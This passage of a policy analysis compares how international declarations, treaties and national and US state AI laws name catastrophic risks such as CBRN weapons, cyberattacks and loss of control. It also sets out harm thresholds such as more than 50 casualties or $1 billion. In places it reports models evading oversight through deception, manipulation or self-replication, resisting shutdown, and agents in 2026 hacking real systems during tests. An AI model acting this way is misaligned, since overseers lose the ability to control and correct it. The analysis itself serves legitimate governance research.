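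This history also partly supports Jernite's complaint that the EU's list reflects the priorities of large developers. The list began in a document that seven such companies had accepted, although the document does not show whether officials or companies proposed the hazards it names. But the G7 governments made substantial changes, adding nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure and the chain reaction. Also, whether a hazard first appeared in a company pledge has no bearing on how dangerous it is.

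The G7 code explicitly lists weapons risks, but it qualifies the list with the words "as appropriate", so a developer may decide that a particular risk does not concern its system. The list also includes both bias and nuclear weapons without ranking them. A separate, firmer passage states that organizations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety. That would implicitly cover help with a mass-casualty attack, though the passage does not define "substantial".

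### The Bletchley Declaration

Unlike the G7 code, the Bletchley Declaration uses the word "catastrophic", and applies it to harm that is "either deliberate or unintentional". It traces the danger to the "most significant capabilities" of frontier models and acknowledges that nobody fully understands them, which makes the risks hard to predict.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* is explicit about catastrophic harm in general and about problems of control, but it does not mention CBRN weapons, or weapons of any kind. The governments are "especially concerned" about risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and they add that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. The declaration covers biological weapons only implicitly, since the reader has to infer from "biotechnology" that the worry is an engineered pathogen. Chemical, radiological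 and nuclear weapons are covered only by the broad phrase "intentional misuse".

All seven G7 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, although it left out the more specific list they had available. China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia also signed. The need to satisfy so many governments may explain the softer wording, but this is only a guess, since the declaration does not record the negotiations.

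### Three texts from Seoul

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced separate texts from leaders, ministers and companies, though people often refer to the "Seoul commitments" as if they were a single document. Only the ministers named weapons in their text.

The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which leaders of ten countries and the EU signed on 21 May, refers to a "broad range of risks" but names none of the catastrophic ones. The leaders supported putting the Hiroshima code into practice, so they endorsed a list that includes CBRN weapons, but they did not repeat any of it. They only "note" the companies' new pledge. An annexed statement on safety science proposes that governments share information about models' capabilities and monitor incidents, but it does not name any weapons either.

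The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a much more specific statement, which appears alongside the leaders' texts in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers recognized that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. Including delivery is useful because someone who has made a toxin still needs a way to spread it. The word "meaningfully" also brings the test close to one of uplift.

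That sentence does not list nuclear or radiological weapons among the things a model might help to build. The ministers did cite UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, but only as existing law that states should follow.

The statement is more precise about control than anything agreed at Bletchley. Its other example of a severe risk is a model's "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight, which it might do by getting around safeguards, using manipulation and deception, or replicating and adapting itself without explicit human approval. A model may be able to copy itself to another server but never try, so a complete assessment has to examine both what the model can do and what it tends to do.

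The ministers' examples of severe risk do not include cyber offense, one of the two domains named in the Bletchley Declaration. The examples are not exhaustive, so the statement still covers it implicitly.

Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign the ministerial statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The law firm Freshfields highlighted China's absence in its account of the summit. China did not sign the vaguer leaders' declaration either, so its absence from the ministerial statement does not show that it objected to the naming of weapons.

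The companies' pledge describes catastrophic risk in a third set of terms. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen companies, including xAI, the South Korean firm Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks "focused on severe risks", to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

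The pledge repeats all eight of the 2023 White House commitments, in their original order, as "current best practices", but it abridges them. The first commitment now calls for red-teaming "for severe and novel threats" and no longer lists the subjects for testing.

Two provisions partly make up for the loss. Thresholds should align with international agreements that bind a company's home government, which could bring in the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. Companies must also give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. But each company writes its own examples, so one could describe a biological attack in detail and leave out loss of control without breaking any express term of the pledge. The coverage is implicit, and its extent depends on what each company later publishes.

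### Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul ministers planned to make "severe" more definite by working with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds of severe risk and define the capabilities that could pose it. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. The text, reproduced by Digital Watch as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), applies only to civil uses of AI and is mostly about access, sustainability and the public interest. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but the only specific risk they committed to keep addressing was AI's threat to information integrity. The statement does not mention weapons, offensive cyber capabilities or loss of control.

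Press accounts differ on how far the summit moved away from safety. *AI Action Summit* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) reported that discussions of AI risks had been "sidelined", whereas Business Standard (2025) described a focus on safety and security. Both descriptions have some basis, because safety remained a general aim in Paris but specific hazards were no longer named.

Business Standard counted 58 countries, including China and India, as signatories, along with the EU and the African Union. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

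A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which addresses safety even less. The full text, published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its seven themes include energy efficiency, skills and access to computing resources. Under the theme of secure and trusted AI, the participants note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognize the importance of "security in AI systems" and of voluntary industry-led measures.

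The declaration is best classed as omitting weapons and loss of control entirely, with at most implicit coverage of cyber risk. On a very broad reading, "potential security aspects" could include cyberattacks, and perhaps biological weapons, but the natural meaning is narrower because the rest of the sentence is about making AI systems secure and trustworthy.

The embassy's copy lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, including Russia, Iran, China and the United States. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organizations.

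The wording has two compatible explanations. One is the host's priorities. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) presents India as having widened the subject from frontier risks to economic growth and social inclusion. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, notes that this was the first summit in the series held in the Global South, where many governments are more immediately worried about access to AI than about its most advanced models.

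The other explanation is American pressure. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, spoke at the summit about rejecting global governance in favor of national sovereignty over AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The trade publication MeriTalk observed that the declaration's framing matches the Trump administration's positions. This does not prove American influence, but it helps explain why the United States found this declaration acceptable after refusing the Paris text.

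### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

A one-page accord signed by President Trump and six companies in September 2026 again named specific hazards. It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, the first of which identifies risks. Companies must monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. They must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

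The accord's list keeps the biological, chemical and cyber risks named in the 2023 commitments but drops radiological risks, self-replication, control of physical systems and societal harms. Neither text mentions nuclear weapons. The word "like" leaves the accord's list open, so it may still implicitly cover the missing hazards.

The clause about hacking is new and closely fits the July 2026 reports of agents acting against real systems during testing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* connects it to the growing practice of giving models access to software tools and computer environments. The clause describes loss of control narrowly. It would apply to an agent that broke into a hospital's network without instructions, but only the general word "alignment" would cover a model that deceived its overseers or resisted shutdown without hacking anything.

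The clause does, however, cover conduct that the state laws do not. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires large-scale deaths, injuries or property damage, while the accord counts any unintended intrusion as a failure, however little damage it does. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and the signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

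Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both had joined the 2023 commitments, which by their own terms last until regulation replaces them, so that older and longer list is still the relevant White House pledge for these two companies. Stan also relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it. If those reports are correct, the head of a company subject to the controls chose which hazards to name.

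### Retreat or division of labor

| Text | Signed or endorsed by | Absent or declined | Catastrophic hazards named |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven US companies | – | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber; self-replication |
| G7 code, October 2023 | Issued by G7 governments for any organization to endorse | – | CBRN weapons; cyber; infrastructure; self-replication |
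| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Russia absent | Catastrophic harm; cybersecurity; control |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China absent | None |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Brazil, China and Ireland absent | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of oversight |
| Seoul companies, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | – | None; "severe risks" only |
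| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | US and UK declined | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and one UN fund at first | – | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | President Trump and six companies | Amazon and Microsoft did not sign | Biological and chemical threats; cyber; unintended hacking |

Governments appear to have retreated from naming catastrophic risk in their summit statements. In May 2024, 27 governments named chemical and biological weapons and agreed to define severe risk. The next summit's statement, nine months later, did neither, and the one after that did not use the word "risk", even though the evidence of severe risk grew stronger over the same period.

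The argument for a division of labor is that a summit of almost ninety governments, most of which host no frontier developer, could reasonably spend its time on access and skills while the jurisdictions with power over developers dealt with catastrophic risk. Five months after the Paris summit, the EU's Code of Practice made CBRN weapons, cyber offense and loss of control compulsory subjects of assessment. California put its own version of them into law that September, and New York and Illinois followed. The Code also requires developers to define risk tiers, which leaves them to set the thresholds. Scientific work continued too, with a new edition of the international report on AI safety in 2026. The Seoul ministers had backed further editions of the report, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* explains.

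The dates fit this account, but there is little other evidence that anyone planned it. The New Delhi text refers only to "complementarity with existing international and other initiatives" and does not assign catastrophic risk to any of them. The group behind the newer rules is also much smaller. China and Brazil both endorsed a text at Bletchley that used the word "catastrophic", but neither has joined the United States in naming a catastrophic hazard in any later text in the table.

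The United Nations might fill that gap. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, where the Secretary-General called for a global system of governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But a dialogue is not an agreed list of dangers, and the position the US took in New Delhi makes its support for such a system unlikely. In Washington, a new Super Intelligence Force is due to produce a national report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

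International agreement on catastrophic risk has therefore weakened, while domestic law in a few places has advanced. Nobody coordinated these changes, and most of the Bletchley governments have no binding replacement. Little legal protection has been lost, since the declarations never imposed duties on anyone, but the loss of agreed wording may prove more serious. The EU's drafters could cite "international approaches" in 2024 because the G7 and Bletchley texts had named the dangers. The New Delhi declaration contains no similar wording for a legislature to cite.

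## Instruments that leave catastrophic risk implicit or out

Several other instruments, like the New Delhi declaration, do not name catastrophic risk. The only binding treaty on AI, the principles of two large international organizations, and South Korea's AI statute address it in general terms at most. They focus mainly on rights, fairness and the reliability of automated decisions. Whether they cover mass-casualty harm depends on how broadly a government interprets terms such as "safety" and "misuse".

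### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is a treaty that obliges parties to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The nearest wording to catastrophic risk is in the convention's preamble, which encourages governments to consider "wider risks and impacts", including those to "human health and the environment". Article 16, the operative provision, requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, judged by their effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Human rights include the right to life, so an engineered epidemic would count as such an effect. The convention therefore covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss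 of control implicitly. Schwab and colleagues searched it for references to uplift toward CBRN weapons and to loss of control, and found neither.

Article 16, however, is not well suited to preventing an epidemic. Parties must take account of a system's "context and intended use", and general-purpose chatbots are not intended for making nerve agents. But parties must also weigh the severity and probability of potential impacts, which would let a government require tests for a rare but very grave misuse. The article calls for testing before first use where appropriate. Each party must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, though a ban on uses might not prevent a company from training a dangerous model.

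The treaty also binds the companies that build frontier models only loosely. It applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a government may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it declares which when it signs or ratifies. Research on systems not yet available for use is outside the treaty unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception could matter for loss of control. The agents that acted against real systems and people during capability tests in 2026 did so before any product launch, and a government could argue that such tests fall within the treaty.

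The argument has no practical effect yet. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, explains that the convention had not entered into force by September 2026. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and only the EU had deposited one. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed. Signatories must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while they decide whether to ratify, but they need not yet carry out its detailed duties. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio relays, calls this "expressive hard law", meaning that governments gain a reputation for supporting a binding treaty before it binds them to much.

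The preamble allows for supplementary instruments on specific issues, so the parties could later add one on weapons or loss of control. The Conference of the Parties, which would consider such an instrument, cannot meet until the convention takes effect.

### The OECD and UNESCO principles

In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Recommendation is not binding, and it applies the same five principles to all AI systems, from credit-scoring programs to frontier models.

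Two passages in the OECD's AI principles come close to covering catastrophic risk, and both got their current wording in a May 2024 revision. Under Principle 1.2, those who develop or operate AI should have safeguards against "intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse". This implicitly covers both a terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon and a student who uses one to cheat. The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* states that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour".

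Principle 1.4 comes close to naming loss of control, since it calls for the abilities that people would lose. But it does not mention that a system might resist being switched off, and its wording applies equally to a factory robot with a faulty sensor. It therefore covers loss of control only implicitly, though a developer would struggle to argue that a model able to evade shutdown complied with it.

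All the G7 governments belong to the OECD, and their Hiroshima code had listed CBRN weapons six months before the revision, so ignorance of such risks does not explain the recommendation's general wording. The revision did name one hazard of generative AI, adding misinformation and disinformation to Principle 1.2. The OECD describes the recommendation as an attempt at a standard flexible enough to last in a fast-moving field. That aim favors broad terms, but it doesn't explain why the revision mentions disinformation and not biological weapons.

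UNESCO adopted its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared and before the public debate about frontier models. Its preamble recognizes AI's "profound and dynamic positive and negative impacts" on societies, ecosystems and human lives. A UNESCO flyer lists the principles, starting with "Proportionality and do no harm" and "Safety and security". Either could apply to a mass-casualty attack, so coverage of catastrophic risk is again implicit.

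A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian research organization, includes the principle that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. This principle concerns delegation, although it sounds like a provision on catastrophic risk. It would apply to an autonomous weapon that selects its own targets or a hospital system that rations ventilators, but not to a model that helps a human poisoner, because the human still decides to kill.

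### South Korea's Framework Act

South Korea's Framework Act of 2025 is a binding statute with duties for model developers, so its wording matters more in practice. Schwab and colleagues find that it names no catastrophic hazard. The nearest subjects they record are critical infrastructure and public health, followed by fundamental rights, financial stability and risks that span several fields.

The Act implicitly covers engineered epidemics and large cyberattacks, because an epidemic would threaten public health and a cyberattack could disable critical infrastructure. It covers loss of control only through the general duty to manage risk. A regulator could apply that duty to a model that resists correction, but could not cite a more specific provision.

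The Act imposes duties on "AI business operators", a category that includes developers and the companies that deploy their systems. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a duty. The detailed findings are the better guide because they identify the provision, so Korea should count as an exception to the abstract's claim.

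Singapore's AI Verify testing framework, updated in 2025, addresses CBRN risk before a model's release, but it is voluntary. The Korean law is less explicit about weapons, but it is more likely to change what a company does because it is binding.

### China's binding rules and its safety framework

China's binding rules are also in a separate document from the text that explicitly addresses catastrophic risk. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. They mainly regulate content. Providers may not generate material that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, among many other prohibitions. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms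 with the regulator.

The measures cover weapons implicitly, since instructions for making a nerve agent would plausibly count as material that endangers national security. They do not cover loss of control. A model that copies itself to another server, for example, has not produced forbidden content. The measures also exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public.

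Chinese cybersecurity bodies published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025 under the guidance of the national internet regulator. The framework explicitly names the danger that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and it treats loss of human control as a separate risk. However, it is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

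Chinese experts also name these hazards. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define catastrophic and existential risks as mainly loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities, in a report whose contributors include staff of Alibaba, Tencent and several official Chinese institutes. They state that the report does not represent any national position, so it is evidence of expert concern rather than policy.

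| Instrument | Legal force | Nearest wording or subject | Weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not in force in September 2026 | Effects on human rights; "wider risks" to human health | Implicit | Implicit |
| OECD recommendation | Non-binding | "Intentional misuse"; ability to override or decommission | Implicit | Implicit, almost explicit |
| UNESCO recommendation | Non-binding | "Do no harm"; "Safety and security" | Implicit | Implicit |
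| Korean Framework Act | Statute | Public health; critical infrastructure | Implicit | Implicit, through general duties |
| Chinese generative AI measures | Binding regulation | Content endangering national security or promoting terrorism | Implicit | Absent |
| Chinese Framework 2.0 | Non-binding | Weapons knowledge; loss of human control | Explicit | Explicit |

### Military and national-security uses

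Many of these instruments also exclude the activities of armies and intelligence services. The Council of Europe convention excludes national defense entirely. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to national security activities, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. In its proposal for an EU decision on the convention, the European Commission (2025) attributes the defense exclusion to the Statute, the Council of Europe's founding document. The drafters inherited that limit, so it does not reflect a judgment that military AI is safe.

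The EU AI Act excludes systems that companies place on the market exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. Korea's Act excludes AI solely for national defense or security and leaves the details to a presidential decree. The Paris summit statement covers only civil uses, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

The words "exclusively" and "solely" limit the military exemption. A company that sells the same general-purpose model to hospitals and to an army has not built it only for military use, so a defense contract should not release the company from its civilian duties. The rules would not cover a model that a company trains for an army and sells to nobody else, or much of what a government builds for itself.

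Such exclusions have reasons besides the Council of Europe's Statute. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and governments are reluctant to let a civilian regulator inspect secret systems. The conventions banning biological and chemical weapons still cover some of the danger, since they bind the states that joined them whether or not those states' scientists use AI. They do not cover a military AI system that escapes its operators' control, which could harm civilians as badly as a commercial one.

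Secrecy also limits what anyone can conclude about coverage. Schwab and colleagues left defense and national security out of their study because governments often regulate these fields through unpublished instruments. A researcher who finds no rule cannot tell whether none exists or whether it is secret. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also confine their assessment to civilian settings, though they acknowledge that military AI brings serious risks.

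### How often rules name these risks

Schwab and colleagues provide the most careful count for civilian law. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases, and ministry and regulator websites in twenty jurisdictions, using the same search terms in each. They looked for rules on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or checking claims about them, prohibitions and ways to detect breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They used a language model to find candidate provisions and propose codes for most records, but a researcher checked every provision against the original. Outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

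The method is well suited to measuring explicit coverage. The researchers recorded a risk only if a specific passage mentioned it, and never inferred one from the industry concerned. They checked each text for CBRN uplift and loss of control before applying the usual tests of relevance, and included in the dataset any text that addressed either one, even if it was about AI in general. Any bias in the count therefore probably favors finding catastrophic risk.

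The dataset contains 382 provisions from 101 instruments, and 85 of the provisions (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have none. The table below shows which hazards the risk-assessment provisions mention. A provision may appear in more than one row.

| Risk named | Risk-assessment provisions |
|---|---|
| Risks cutting across several fields | 29 |
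| Fundamental rights | 21 |
| Cyber | 21 |
| Democracy and manipulation | 15 |
| CBRN uplift | 11 |
| Loss of control | 11 |
| Concentration of power | 5 |

At least five of the eleven CBRN provisions, and at least five of the eleven on loss of control, are EU provisions that apply before a model's release. The only other CBRN provision that applies at that stage is Singapore's, which is voluntary. Several of the remaining provisions assign responsibility to a public authority. For example, Taiwan's risk classification framework has government departments sort AI risks across fifteen fields.

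Even the EU figures overstate binding coverage. Only one of the EU's risk-assessment provisions in the dataset is hard law, so at least four of the five provisions on each hazard must be soft law, such as the Code of Practice. UK documents name a wider range of risks than those of any other non-EU jurisdiction, but they only recommend action.

Outright bans are even rarer. Of 127 prohibitions, one concerns CBRN weapons and none concerns offensive cyber capability. Loss of control appears more often, mostly in ethics documents from the United Arab Emirates, but governments describe it so differently that they might mean separate problems. The Emirati texts say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and a working kill switch, while India wants human approval for critical actions.

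The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the sample does not represent the world. They built their categories partly from the EU AI Act, so it is unsurprising that the EU fits them best. The counts measure how many provisions mention a hazard, not how well anyone manages it.

A larger mapping by the MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET is less helpful on this question. It uses a language model to classify more than 1,000 documents from a 23 March 2026 snapshot of the AGORA archive by the risks they cover. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the most covered risks include security vulnerabilities, governance failure and loss of privacy, and that the least covered include AI welfare, risks from interactions among AI agents, and environmental harm. Weapons and mass harm are in neither the top five nor the bottom five. The taxonomy also groups them with cyberattacks, so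 even an exact count would not separate bills about pathogens from those about hacking.

According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. A fuller validation study was still under way when the project published its results. The team found that the classifier tends to credit a document with covering a risk when the document only contains governance language. Coverage of weapons and mass harm, which ranked in the middle, may therefore be overstated, although the same error could inflate the other categories too.

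Most of the documents are also American proposals written in English, and the majority are federal. Members of Congress can introduce dozens of bills that mention biological weapons without any becoming law. The mapping therefore shows what American legislators talk about. Schwab and colleagues are the better source on what governments elsewhere have adopted.

### Whether general law already covers the harm

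An instrument's silence on catastrophic risk would matter less if other laws covered the same risks. Murder, terrorism and possession of biological weapons were crimes long before language models existed. The OECD similarly notes in its preamble that existing legal frameworks "already have relevance to AI", citing those on human rights, consumer and data protection, intellectual property, business conduct and competition. It adds that some frameworks may need reassessment.

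Criminal law is suited to deciding who should go to prison after an attack, but it is a poor way to make a developer test a model beforehand. A company that neither knew about an attack nor wanted it would rarely be an accomplice, and an attacker who expects to die has little reason to fear a prison sentence. Criminal law is even less suited to loss of control, because there may be no person with the intent that most serious crimes require.

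The prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found target what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. A regulator can test a capability before release, but it can usually enforce a rule about use only after someone has broken it. Of 39 absolute prohibitions in the sample, 27 include no means of detecting a breach and depend on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to a company's reputation. That may be tolerable for fraud, where victims complain and courts can order repayment, but the first complaint about a pathogen could come after people have already fallen ill.

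Broad regulatory duties are a more serious alternative. Regulators already know the companies they supervise and have power over them. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance on AI can expect questions at the next inspection even if the guidance is not law, and counting only binding law would miss this pressure. Schwab and colleagues found 21 provisions in financial services, 15 of them backed by a regulator with enforcement powers. A Japanese expert told them that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the UK, regulatory duties have already produced a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience.

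But the pressure reaches only companies that the regulator already supervises, and a reporting duty applies only to the events it was written for. If someone learns from a model how to grow a pathogen, that need not involve a bank outage, stolen personal data or a suspicious payment, so those reporting systems could all work as designed and receive no report. An assessment of fundamental rights could also miss the danger, because it usually examines how one system treats the people it affects in one setting.

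Korea's Act avoids much of this difficulty because it applies to developers and requires them to manage risk. Korean regulators could probably ask about biological weapons under the heading of public health, but it is less certain that they will.

Some of the omissions elsewhere are deliberate. Governments that host no frontier developer cannot license or tax the companies that build the models, so they write rules for organisations they can regulate, including hospitals, banks, online platforms and their own departments. Schwab and colleagues suggest treating this as a different design rather than a failed attempt to regulate models. The approach is sensible for biased decisions or careless use, but it works badly for weapons uplift, because a hospital that buys a chatbot cannot determine whether the same model can help someone culture anthrax.

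## How severe a harm must be to count

Of the instruments described so far, only the three American state laws set a numerical threshold for the harm that makes a risk catastrophic. The EU's AI Act has a qualitative test, and the declarations use words such as "severe" and "catastrophic" without defining them. The choice of definition matters most for mid-range harms, such as an attack that kills dozens of people, since almost any definition would include an engineered pandemic.

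### More than fifty people or more than a billion dollars

SB 53, the final RAISE Act and SB 315 contain the same test. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, from development and storage to use and deployment, will contribute materially to one of two results:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

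The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does something on the statutory list, such as giving expert help with a weapon or evading control. AGORA's copy of the California act and the texts published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly use the same wording, apart from how they write numbers.

Either result is enough. Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total, so one death and fifty serious injuries would qualify, but a total of exactly fifty would not. Property can be tangible or intangible. New York's act excludes lost equity value, such as a fall in a company's share price, and Gluck reports the same exclusion in California. None of the three acts defines "serious injury" or "single incident".

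The test applies to a risk, so a developer has to judge it before any harm occurs. The acts give figures for how large the harm must be, but not for how likely. A developer might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of 200 deaths immaterial, and an attorney general might disagree.

Secondary accounts often get the test wrong. CSIS mentions only deaths and joins the two thresholds with "and", which would exclude a nerve-agent attack that killed thousands of people but left buildings intact. Gluck's table gives "50+" people and "at least $1 billion", which would include an incident with exactly fifty casualties. In *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, Fine adds the word "cause" before the billion dollars when quoting the California definition. This could suggest that a developer must cause the financial loss outright, whereas the act requires only a material contribution to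 either result.

### Where the figures came from

The harm thresholds have changed several times since SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to CSIS, that bill covered mass casualties from CBRN weapons, other mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and grave harm to public safety and security. CSIS gives no number for "mass casualties". SB 53 followed a report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

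New York's RAISE bill had a casualty threshold from the start. The text the New York State Senate published in March 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. The version the legislature passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept both figures. California's SB 53 also began with a threshold of 100 people, according to CSIS, but legislators reduced it to 50 in the version they sent to the governor.

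| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Financial harm | Single incident required |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 (as CSIS describes it) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Not stated by CSIS |
| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property" | No |
| SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes |
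| RAISE, final text, 2026 | More than 50 | Same as SB 53 | Yes |
| SB 315, 2026 | More than 50 | Same as SB 53 | Yes |

CSIS describes a move from SB 1047's broad definition toward a narrower one. The monetary threshold did double, and the general category of grave harm to public safety disappeared. It is less clear that the definition narrowed for casualties, because a court might have required more than 51 victims to find mass casualties under SB 1047. The current figure is also about half the one New York first proposed.

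New York's final text halved the number of people who must be harmed to meet the threshold, but it added a requirement that the harm come from a single incident. The June 2025 text had counted all the harm that a developer's use, storage or release of a model "caused or materially enabled". The threshold also had more serious consequences in the June text, which prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

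California's legislature did not explain in its findings why it chose fifty as the casualty figure. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" in which other states' bills moved quickly toward the final version of SB 53. The casualty figure fits that pattern, since New York, Illinois and the sponsors of a pending Massachusetts bill all adopted it after California.

Readers of 2025 summaries may still find the older figure of 100, sometimes misstated. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) gives the threshold as "more than 100 people", which would exclude an incident with exactly 100 victims. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* gives it as 100 million people, a millionfold error that would mean almost no incident could qualify by its casualty count.

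### Definitions without numbers

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the EU market and the ability to spread at scale across the value chain, but it sets no numerical threshold for either. The state laws count the victims or losses of one event, while the EU definition depends partly on how widely a danger can spread through the products that other companies build on a model. A fault that did moderate damage in each of a thousand products might qualify in the EU but not in California. An accident that killed sixty people but was confined to a developer's own laboratory could meet California's test, though the developer might argue in the EU that nothing had spread along the value chain.

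Section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110 referred to "a serious risk", the Bletchley Declaration to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and the Seoul company pledge to "severe risks". None of these texts defines the point at which a serious harm becomes catastrophic.

The Seoul ministers' statement doesn't set a numerical threshold either, but its examples of severe risk partly substitute for one by describing what a model can do. Under the statement, a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group make a chemical weapon poses a severe risk, however many people the weapon might kill. This avoids having to predict a death toll, which nobody can do with much accuracy before an attack.

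### The CSIS comparison

CSIS compared the thresholds in a wider study of nine frameworks, with analysis through June 2026. Six are state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others are the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul company pledge, and a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed. CSIS chose Anthropic's proposal over Google's and OpenAI's internal frameworks because Anthropic published it during the main state debates and intended it for legislators.

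The study compares what each framework requires, whom it binds, which models and risks it covers, and how severe the harm must be. Its main finding is that the frameworks use largely similar methods. All nine involve a written safety framework, published at least in part, along with risk assessment and mitigation. They differ much more in which models and harms they cover.

All six state bills cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and four also cover loss of control. The EU's Code is broader and includes risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

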